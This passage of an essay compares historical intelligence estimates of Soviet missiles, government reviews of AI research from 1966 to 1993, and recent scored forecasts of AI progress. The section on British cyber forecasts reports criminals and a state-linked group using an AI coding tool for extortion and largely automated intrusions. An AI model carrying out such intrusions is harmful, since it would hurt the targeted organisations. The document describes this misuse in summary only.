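| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10 to 25 | somewhat fewer |

By early 1960 the analysts were trying to estimate what the Soviets would build. In January the new defense secretary, Thomas Gates, said that fresh intelligence and "new" methods of calculation made the country's position look better than people had feared. In *The Missile Gap*, the journalist Rovere (1960) complained that the truth seemed "increasingly unattainable".

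The new method still had no launch sites to work from, as Dulles admitted to Senate staff that month, according to the CIA's *Testimony for the Senate Aeronautical and Space Sciences Committee*. The staff asked several times for a margin of error, and a CIA officer replied that the estimate involved so much judgment that it would be extremely difficult to give one. Dulles did think the estimates had improved, partly because of 15 recent test flights and partly because of speeches by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. As a rule of thumb, he considered Khrushchev fairly accurate about existing facts that were widely known in the Soviet Union. But the size of the missile force was a secret there too, and Khrushchev was bluffing about it.

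In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (February 1960), analysts began by calculating that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961 to be very sure of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. Only a crash programme could supply that many, and the analysts saw no sign of one. They therefore estimated that the Soviets would have 140 to 200, which they thought would give Moscow a substantial deterrent and some ability to strike first. Six months later, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* conceded that such calculations varied too much with the assumptions to be a reliable guide to Soviet goals, but the CIA's own figure for mid-1961 stayed at about 150.

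By then they had evidence to the contrary. In April 1960 a group of officers from the armed services, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site. An NSA analyst who joined the permanent group set up afterwards describes this in the NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*. The August estimate also stated that nobody had positively identified a site anywhere else. The estimators followed a rule, described by Stoertz, that a lack of firm evidence of deployment could not count as evidence that there was none.

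In February 1961, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates, dictated a note admitting that he would have preferred not to estimate how many ICBMs the Soviets had at all. The evidence was "fragmentary and equivocal", but the ICBM was too great a threat for the agencies to stay silent.

### Did each service see what it needed to see?

Any agency on the board that approved the estimates could record a dissent, and agencies recorded many on the ICBM estimates. The table shows how many launchers each agency expected in August 1960. The figures for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

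| Agency | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| State Department and Joint Staff | nearer 200 than 150 | between 400 and 700 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

The Air Force flew the bombers and was building America's own ICBMs, so a large Soviet force helped its budget. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird, both former CIA analysts, write that the worst exaggerations came from the service that stood to gain. The Air Force's estimate of Soviet heavy bombers was also higher than the others. In February 1960 it expected 200 of them by mid-1964, while the majority expected 120 and the Army 75.

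The Army's low estimates also suited its interests, since money spent on long-range missiles would not go to the Army. The Navy had incentives in both directions. It wanted a share of the same budget, but it was also building missile submarines, and a Soviet force able to wreck American air bases would have been a good argument for buying more of them. The State Department had no weapons to buy, yet its estimates were close to the Air Force's.

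Budget interest explains fairly well why some services gave higher estimates than others, but much less well why all of them were too high. In December 1957, when the overestimate was greatest, all the services accepted the timetable, and the Army's recorded objection was about the missile's range. In February 1960, the Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was 185, which fell within the majority's range of estimates. Even the Army and Navy's figure of 50 was at least double the real number.

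The services also gave reasons that should be judged separately from their budget motives. The Air Force argued that the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority" and would not settle for deterrence. The Army argued, correctly, that the failure to find launch sites was itself important evidence, and that setting it aside led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

### What the photographs changed

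The Lockheed U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters, took the first useful pictures of the Soviet missile programme. It photographed the missile test site at Tyuratam in August 1957, but it covered little of the territory where the Soviets might have deployed missiles. Eisenhower stopped flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. He ended them after the Soviets shot down Gary Powers's U-2 on 1 May 1960.

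The satellite programme, called Corona, first succeeded that August, on its fourteenth attempt. Bird and Bird report that the first fully successful satellite returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, though in less detail. As more satellites flew, analysts could check one suspected site after another. They also learned what to look for, because launch sites in the field closely resembled the installations at the test range. Analysts could now observe the sites in photographs instead of reasoning from factories and targets, much as direct testing lets assessors observe what an AI model can do.

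The rule that absence of evidence proves nothing was sensible when photographic coverage of the Soviet Union was poor, but it became wrong as coverage grew. Analysts in 1961 assumed eight launchers for each new missile complex, so 150 launchers would have needed about 19 complexes. If the Soviets had scattered these at random over the likely areas, a search of 5 per cent of those areas would have had a 38 per cent chance (0.95¹⁹) of missing them all, so finding nothing would have proved very little. A search of half the areas would have had about a one in 500,000 chance (0.5¹⁹) of missing them all. The true probabilities would differ, because real sites need railways and so do not lie at random, and because photographs can mislead, but they would still fall as coverage grew.

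By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the likely areas. They had found five confirmed or possible complexes, two of them in places they had not suspected, and many suspected places had turned out to be empty. In the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, down from 50 to 100 fifteen weeks earlier. The agency's acting director had already called the earlier figure "probably too high" in a paper for President Kennedy, which Cabell sent to the White House on 6 September (*Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*, 1961).

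Analysts also had new evidence besides the photographs. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that spring that Khrushchev had been bluffing and had very few working ICBMs. Analysts had also seen the Soviets begin testing a new generation of missiles. The first ICBM flew well but was too cumbersome to deploy in quantity, and analysts now concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for its successor. Soviet industry could have built many more, so the estimate of its capacity may have been roughly right even though the forecast based on it was badly wrong.

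The Air Force dissented again. It estimated that the Soviets had about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and would have 250 by mid-1963, while the majority expected 75 to 125 by then. This dissent is better evidence of self-interest, or at least of stubbornness, than the earlier ones, because the other services had now seen much the same evidence and lowered their estimates. Yet an Air Force major, Robert Wills, had chaired the permanent group that checked the sites his own service suspected. The NSA's member of that group recalled that its officers put their agencies' positions aside. That is one participant's favourable memory, but it suggests that reviewing evidence site by site left less room for an agency's general view of Soviet ambitions.

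### Distance, interest or overcorrection

Stoertz attributes the CIA's misjudgments mainly to distance. Soviet secrecy shut out nearly every source, and the United States had too little experience with its own missiles to judge the little information it had. This inexperience was a new problem, because in 1949 the analysts could consult people who had built an atomic bomb, whereas the first American ICBM did not become operational until September 1959. Experts who reviewed the CIA's work after Sputnik thought the United States was two to three years behind the Soviet Union in experience with ballistic missiles. That may be why few people guessed that a missile could pass its flight tests and still be a poor weapon to deploy.

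Distance made a large error possible but did not determine its direction. The same agencies were nearly right about the Soviet Union's medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe. In February 1960 they predicted 250 launchers by mid-1961, and in September 1961 they judged that there were 250 to 300. They had assumed that the Soviets would build what they could, which happened to give the right answer here because the Soviets did build these missiles in bulk. British analysts, who had very similar raw intelligence but started from different assumptions, did better than the Americans on ICBMs and rather badly on medium-range missiles.

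The assumption that the Soviets would build as many weapons as they could was older than Sputnik. At an air show in 1955, the Soviets seem to have flown the same ten heavy bombers past more than once, in different formations. Observers counted at least 20 and inferred a fleet of up to 40. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, American estimates of bomber production then stayed well above the true figure until the end of 1957. When the bombers failed to appear, the analysts kept this assumption. Stoertz lists the curtailed bomber programme among their reasons for expecting more missiles, since they presumed that the Soviets had moved the effort there.

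Overcorrection certainly played a part after 1957. The agencies brought forward a date that had been about right, and Stoertz writes that they then meant to retreat gradually from their first figures. This helps explain why the numbers came down in steps while there was still no evidence of a large force. Less evidence connects the overestimate with the failure of 1949. Stoertz's list of influences on the estimators includes Sputnik, Khrushchev's statements and Soviet progress with shorter-range missiles, but not the atomic bomb.

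Writers also disagree about how much to blame the estimates. Stoertz holds that they contributed to the missile gap scare without causing it. Bird and Bird call them reasonable but wrong, and give more weight to leaks and defence budget politics. John Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election, and the NSA's analyst defends him, arguing that he only repeated what the intelligence agencies then believed. Any gap was in America's favour by 1961, and Bird and Bird think this was probably true as early as 1959.

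Later in the 1960s the forecasts erred in the other direction and underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that analysts failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force. By then analysts had an accurate count of existing launchers from satellites, but they still had to guess how many more the Soviets would decide to build.

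## Government reviews of AI research, 1966 to 1993

American analysts could not see Soviet bombs or missiles, but AI research in the 1960s and 1970s was open. Governments funded it, and universities did much of the work and published the results. Officials who doubted that the money was well spent could ask someone to read the papers and watch the programs run. Because these reviewers had access to the research, any distance between them and the frontier came mostly from a lack of expertise.

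A reviewer who predicts slow progress in a field may persuade a government to cut its funding, and progress may then slow for that reason. In this respect, the reviewers' forecasts are harder to score than estimates of Soviet missiles, which did not change how many the Soviets built.

### Machine translation and ALPAC

By 1963 the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had been funding machine translation research for about ten years, mainly to read Soviet science. The foundation's director, acting for all three, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. *Language and Machines*, ALPAC's 1966 report, has 34 pages and 20 appendices.

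The committee was close to the research. According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, two members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. Alan Perlis worked on AI, and the other members were linguists and a psychologist. The committee also heard evidence from people still running translation projects.

Much of the committee's evidence was good. In one test, people who read physics papers in raw machine translation were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Comprehension was still 13 per cent lower after an editor had corrected the machine's output. The committee also printed samples, including one in which the Air Force's system turned the cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics", because Russian has one word for cell and cage and another for tissue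 and fabric.

The Air Force's machine translations, with human editing, also cost more than outside contractors charged, at $36 per 1,000 Russian words compared with $33. The committee found no shortage of translators. One government translation service, which charged $16 per 1,000 English words, in an average month used only about 300 of the 4,000 translators it had under contract.

The 1966 report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It described a breakthrough as very unlikely to come quickly, but not as impossible. Victor Yngve, who worked on machine translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), largely agreed. He told John Pierce, the committee's chairman, that the current output was useless without editing, that fully automatic translation would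 work some day, and that it was "anybody's guess" when researchers would have the necessary knowledge.

Hutchins finds several faults in the committee's case. The committee compared the samples with far more readable sentences from a 1954 demonstration, which was designed to handle only a restricted set of sentences. Of the 22 translators who tried editing machine output, eight found it harder than translating, eight found it easier and six found it about the same, but in its main text the committee quoted at length a translator who thought it a waste of effort. The committee's figure of $20 million for government spending was also too high. Hutchins puts the amount that went to American research on machine translation nearer $12 or $13 million.

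The committee wanted the government to keep supporting computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, and Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year. The academy forwarded that figure because some feared that officials would use the report as a reason to stop all funding. Officials more or less did stop funding machine translation. Nelson (1967) found only a small number of American institutions still working on it, and Hutchins writes that substantial funding stopped for some twenty years. Several projects had ended before the committee reported, so it did not cause all of the decline. One project at the University of Texas lasted until 1975.

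One of the four systems ALPAC sampled was probably a forerunner of SYSTRAN, which the Air Force adopted for Russian in 1970. SYSTRAN's output was rough, so whether ALPAC's forecast failed within four years depends on what counts as "useful". The committee more clearly misjudged demand, because it considered only what American agencies and scientists needed, chiefly from Russian, and overlooked international business. Research continued in Europe and Japan, and Hutchins, in *Machine Translation*, dates the field's revival to the 1980s.

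### Lighthill's 39 days

The British review grew out of a dispute over a computer. AI researchers at Edinburgh wanted an American machine, the PDP-10, because the leading American laboratories wrote their software for it. The Science Research Council, which funded most university science, worried about the cost, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, the Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge and an authority on fluid dynamics, to review AI research.

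Lighthill had never worked on AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. Lighthill's papers show that this came to 39 working days, at £12.60 a day (Agar, 2020, *What is science for?*). Agar also found that the council had given Lighthill preliminary guidance, although it presented his report as independent. Lighthill finished the report in July 1972, and the council published it the next year with four replies (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, *Lighthill Report*).

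Lighthill sorted the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or work out chemical structures. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. He thought both had achieved something, though less than people had hoped. Category B was "building robots", by which he meant any program or device that imitated a human ability without doing a useful job, including programs that played chess or stacked imaginary blocks. It was meant to connect A and C, and Lighthill judged that it had failed.

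He blamed above all the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows much faster than the knowledge it is given. If a robot can choose among ten actions at each of ten steps, it has 10¹⁰, or ten billion, possible plans. Adding ten more actions raises the number to 20¹⁰, about 1,000 times as many, and searching them all in the same time would take a computer about 1,000 times faster.

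Programs got round this with heuristics, rules of thumb about where to look. If a rule leaves only two sensible actions at each step, the robot has only 1,024 (2¹⁰) plans to check. Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked but objected that people had to supply them separately for every subject. He praised DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, and credited its success to the detailed knowledge of chemistry its makers had put into it. He saw no sign of a program that could acquire such knowledge for itself across a wide field.

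The best evidence against Lighthill was a program by Terry Winograd at MIT that could converse in English about blocks on a table. Lighthill admired it and devoted a postscript to it. But the program needed a large computer to hold a slow conversation about a very small world, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the method to a much wider one.

### What the researchers replied

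Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied to Lighthill that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and that finding good heuristics was the purpose of category B. He proposed that B should stand for basic research. He wrote that nobody could yet know how well heuristics would work when combined with large amounts of knowledge, so Lighthill's pessimism was almost "an act of faith".

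Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, complained that Lighthill had read the work of the leading American researchers without asking for their views, though the American effort was at least twenty times the size of Britain's. He compared experimental robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight rather than for their own sake.

In June 1973 Lighthill debated Michie, the psychologist Richard Gregory and John McCarthy of Stanford, a founder of the field, at the Royal Institution. The BBC billed the programme as *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. McCarthy's notes for it, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), open with the claim that AI studies intellectual mechanisms independently of applications and of how brains work. Lighthill's categories excluded such a subject. McCarthy made the same argument at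 greater length in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, but he also conceded that some colleagues had published predictions that failed, and he called AI "only moderately successful" so far.

Some of the criticism in the replies came from experts. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, wrote that he basically agreed with Lighthill. Sutherland, though enthusiastic, thought that much of the British work was about seven years behind the American, and that spending £1 million on it at once would be a waste. Michie, who rejected that view of British research, led the group that wanted the computer.

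It is also hard to blame Lighthill's verdict on ignorance. The council had a financial reason to welcome a critical report, and Agar argues that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. He might have reached the same view of category B even after two years of study.

Lighthill made no costed recommendations, but he predicted that category B would lose prestige and then funding. He was writing for the council that controlled much of that funding in Britain. An overview published with the symposium describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI, lasting almost a decade, among British academics and at the council. Lighthill still defended his report in 1982, when he told the council's new chairman that it had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, with Michie sidelined.

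By then Needham had changed his advice. In October 1982 he and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI for the council and, as Agar reports, recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan gave Britain another reason to reconsider in 1982. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry had presented plans in Tokyo for a "fifth generation" of computers, which would reason with stored knowledge instead of mainly doing arithmetic. The ten-year project began in spring 1982 under Kazuhiro Fuchi. Its early planning documents described machines that would understand speech and translate between languages with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 per cent accuracy, with people handling the rest.

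Western governments took Japan's AI plan very seriously. Japanese companies had just overtaken American ones in the newest memory chips, and many people assumed that the same ministry and companies could do the same in AI. Success in manufacturing was a poor basis for that assumption, because a chipmaker knows what it is trying to make, while nobody knew how to build a machine that understood speech.

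Experts encouraged the alarm. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, Edward Feigenbaum, who helped build DENDRAL, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing and called for a national effort in response. Feigenbaum knew as much about the subject as anyone in the West, but he also worked in the field that would receive the money.

In Britain, a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom recommended a joint programme of government, industry and universities. The Alvey programme started in 1983 with about £350 million over five years, including £200 million from the government. Part of the money went to "intelligent knowledge-based systems", which covered much of the research that funders had cut after the Lighthill report. The programme did more for research and for cooperation between companies and universities than for Britain's share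 of the computer market.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched its Strategic Computing programme in 1983 in response to Japan's plan, which also helped it win the money from Congress. DARPA had funded American AI since the 1960s, so its managers were close to the research. They promised a vehicle that drove itself, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put the extra spending at $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. By 1987 the vehicle could follow a road at about 20 kilometres an hour, but it was far from ready for a battlefield. The programme produced better parallel computers, which work on many parts of a problem at once, and some useful planning software, but not the general machine intelligence its founders had hoped for.

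Japan's project fell short in much the same way. By the time it ended in 1992, after spending roughly $400 million, its engineers had built parallel computers with up to 512 processors and written a good deal of software for them, but none of their machines could converse or translate as the early plans had imagined. Ordinary workstations had become so fast that few customers wanted special hardware for logical reasoning, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

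The alarm in the West came from comparing what Japan hoped to achieve with what Western laboratories had already achieved. The fear of a missile gap had rested on a similarly lopsided comparison. Secrecy cannot explain the West's overestimate of Japan, because Japan had published its plans.

### Descriptions and forecasts

The reviews of 1966 and 1973 described the AI of their own time well. Machine translation was bad and expensive. Chess programs played like decent club players, as Lighthill said, and McCarthy did not dispute it. The forecasts in the table were less accurate, regardless of who made them.

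| Forecast | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No immediate prospect of useful machine translation | ALPAC, 1966 | Broadly right for a few years; arguable from 1970 |
| All-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge possible in the 1980s | Scientists who wrote to Lighthill, 1972 | Wrong |
| No general system that learns and handles a large body of knowledge before 2000 | Lighthill, reporting a common view, 1972 | Right |
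| Reading handwriting "completely out of reach" | Lighthill, 1972 | Wrong by the mid-1990s, when machines read handwritten amounts on cheques |
| AI splits into separate fields by 1997 | Lighthill, 1972 | Largely right, later reversed |
| A program beats a chess master in a match by 1978 | McCarthy, who bet £250 on it | Wrong |
| Translation at 90 per cent accuracy within about ten years | Japanese planners, 1981 | Not achieved |

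Insiders had promised too much, and Lighthill's general view was closer to the truth than the optimists' over ten or even twenty-five years. A later defence of him, *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, cites a newspaper report from July 1990 of slow growth and big cutbacks in the American AI industry. His report cannot have caused that slump, since the American government kept funding AI in the 1970s and increased its spending in the 1980s.

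The pessimists look worse when judged over fifty years. The leading models of 2026 are general systems that translate, converse and write programs, and they learned most of their knowledge from data rather than from rules written by experts. Lighthill treated the need for hand-written knowledge as a lasting limit, but it was a limit of the methods he had seen. He was careful not to speculate beyond the end of the century, but funding bodies that give up on a field do not usually set a date to reconsider.

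Experts largely shared Lighthill's mistake, so expertise would not have saved him from it. Sutherland wrote that no solution was in sight to the problem of making a program create its own heuristics. McCarthy thought researchers would have to work out how to represent knowledge before machines could acquire much of it, and he listed statistical decision theory among the mathematics that had "little relevance to AI". Statistical learning turned out to be the way forward. Lighthill himself mildly praised theorists of neural networks, the ancestors of today's models, and placed them in his approved category C.

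McCarthy and Lighthill both misjudged computer chess. McCarthy expected that a program would need to recognise patterns, as strong players do, before it could play like a master. Lighthill thought that the intelligence in a chess program came from the people who wrote its rules for judging a position, and that the computer added only speed and reliability. In May 1997, two months before the end of Lighthill's twenty-five-year forecast period, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using rules tuned by human experts and a search of some 200 million positions a second. Lighthill had described the method correctly but had not foreseen how far it could go.

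## Forecasts of AI progress checked against events

Lighthill and McCarthy made most of their forecasts in words rather than numbers, which left room to argue about whether they had been right. Since 2022, forecasters have attached dates and probabilities to many predictions about AI, and enough of those dates have passed to test whether people closer to the AI companies forecast better. Officials made only a few of these predictions, mostly about cyberattacks.

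### British forecasts of AI in cyberattacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has published two sets of forecasts that are old enough to check against events. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covers the following two years. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. Both draw on secret intelligence, information from industry and published research.

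British intelligence analysts use a standard scale that gives each phrase a range of probabilities. "Almost certain" means at least 95 per cent, "highly likely" 80 to 90, "likely" 55 to 75, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50, "unlikely" 25 to 35 and "remote chance" no more than 5. The CIA had no such scale in 1948, when it called an early Soviet bomb "remotely possible".

| Judgment | Date | Probability | Outcome by December 2026 |
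|---|---|---|---|
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks within two years | January 2024 | Almost certain | Happened, amount unknown |
| Attackers achieve the more advanced uses before 2025 | January 2024 | Unlikely | No known case |
| Only attackers with good data, expertise and money manage sophisticated uses | January 2024 | Highly likely | True in 2024, doubtful in 2025 |
| AI improves existing methods instead of creating new ones | May 2025 | Highly likely | True so far |
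| More states and criminals gain AI tools for intrusion | May 2025 | Highly likely | Happened |
| Attackers develop fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | May 2025 | Unlikely | Open |
| Everyone has AI for cyber defence by 2027 | May 2025 | Remote chance | Has not happened |

The NCSC's main judgment in 2024 was that AI would "almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks". In its annual review later that year, the agency reported that criminals were already using AI to do this (NCSC, 2024). But the agency was assessing its own forecast, and nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without AI.

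The agency was less accurate about what attackers would need. It expected sophisticated uses of AI to remain limited to attackers with enough malware, money and skill to train a model. But in August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The criminal did not need to train a model because Anthropic had already trained one for its ordinary customers. American analysts had made a similar mistake about uranium ore. NCSC had, however, allowed a "realistic possibility" that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread, and by May 2025 it expected most groups to use commercial or open models.

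One 2025 forecast held that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled attackers would have to "remain in the loop". Four months later, Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state group. Anthropic reported that Claude Code did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six points in each operation. The campaign came close to contradicting the forecast but did not, because people were still involved.

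In November 2026, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software that security testers had written to check their own defences, which lets a model plan and carry out an intrusion by itself. They ran it on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency found that attackers with these tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people without them, and that the attacks cost little to run. But they exploited only known weaknesses, and the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. This fits the judgment that AI would improve existing methods. The forecast about full automation is still unresolved, partly because an automated attack on a familiar weakness may not count as "advanced", and partly because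 "to 2027" could mean the start of that year or the end.

The evidence on novelty comes only from attacks that somebody noticed. Current tools are easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that future ones might not be. The attackers also used cheap models rather than the best ones. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) came out on 1 December, after two models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A capability can exist for months before criminals can use it cheaply. A forecast that is still correct about attacks may therefore already be wrong about what models can do.

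Taking the midpoint of each range, the five judgments in the table that have held up have an average Brier score of about 0.03, where 0 is perfect. This is less impressive than it looks, because most of them only predicted that something already under way would continue. The forecast about a fully automated advanced attack will score 0.49 if one occurs before the deadline. The agency was also vaguest where the stakes were highest. It saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lagged or stayed the same. A 45 per cent forecast scores about 0.2 or 0.3 whatever happens, and this one can't be judged wrong if defences improve. The 2024 forecasts were also conditional, since they assumed no breakthrough in "transformative AI".

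The NCSC got the direction right in both assessments, but it seems to have expected slower change than occurred. In November 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Software companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, though experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. The agency has since extended its forecasts to 2028 (NCSC, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, 2026) and expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026).

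American intelligence agencies have published fewer forecasts that anyone can score. Their annual threat assessment of March 2025 judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. Because 2030 is China's target date, the judgment could be right even if China fails. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, their alliance with agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, issued an alert that AI would transform cyber attack and defence, adding that "The timeline is not years, it is months." The rise in attacks that Britain reported from September supports this, but the alert gave no probability and "transform" is too vague to test.

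### Who underestimated AI by most

Outside government, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with events (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of forecasting, mostly on politics) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

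The numerical questions in the table come mostly from a panel that Todd joined in August 2025. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. The time horizon, measured by the research organisation METR, is the length of software task that a model completes with 80 per cent success, where length is the time a skilled human would take.

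| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most others lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd 23%, average well below that | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | Most 3 hours, Todd 6 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists, end of 2025 | Most 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's yearly revenue rate, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

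Five related questions are a small sample, and some forecasts were not too low. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output so far.

There is even less evidence on company leaders, because they did not answer these questions. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that what they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen. In March 2025, for example, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this false for September 2025 and adds that the number of lines is the wrong measure anyway. Under Todd's rule, the deadline would be September 2026. Company leaders also know about models that nobody else has seen and decide when to release them, which gives them a forecasting advantage that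 no outsider could match by skill.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a group led by a former OpenAI researcher, predicted very rapid progress. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group judged that events were moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as predicted. Yet even this scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

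Mathematics fits the ranking badly. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, which its AI had found. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. The surveyed researchers knew far more about AI than the public does, but many did not work at the companies building the largest models.

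Todd attributes his errors to how he extrapolated trends and does not cite lack of access. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low test scores. On the usual curve of progress, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as 10 to 20, so someone who sees a gain of two points and expects another two will forecast far too low. Anyone who followed published results could see both trends.

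### Closeness or optimism

In 2022 the US-based Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that it could score 38 of the answers by 2025. Four concerned AI achievements, including the mathematics Olympiad gold medal that both groups had thought very unlikely. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

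| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts clearly did better than the superforecasters here, as Todd's ranking would suggest. If each outcome counts as a yes-or-no forecast, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both groups did worse than always answering 50 per cent, which would have scored 0.25.

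Over all 38 questions, though, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate, partly because both groups overestimated progress in green technology and the experts did so by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

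Experts in these fields may have been more optimistic about their own technologies, which made their forecasts more accurate when progress was fast and less accurate when it was slow. If so, Todd's ranking of the public, superforecasters, experts and company leaders may partly reflect how fast each group expects AI to advance. In a period of unusually rapid progress, the groups with the boldest forecasts will look the best informed. In the 1970s, by contrast, some of the scientists who wrote to Lighthill wrongly expected all-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s.

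The Institute's newer data weaken the ranking further, because even if superforecasters were slower than experts in 2022, they had caught up by 2026. The Institute runs the panel that Todd joined, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In April and May 2026 it asked members for the longest METR time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The median forecast for when models would manage eight-hour tasks was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Superforecasters had also raised their view of AI's importance by about twice as much as experts had since the previous summer.

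The same question also gives the best evidence that access matters. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest published time horizon was an hour and a half. On 8 May, with the survey still running, METR published a time horizon of three hours and six minutes for Claude Mythos. Todd dates that performance to April, so the model probably existed while panellists had only a figure half as high to work from. Anthropic's staff could have answered more accurately because they had access to the model, even if they were no better at forecasting.

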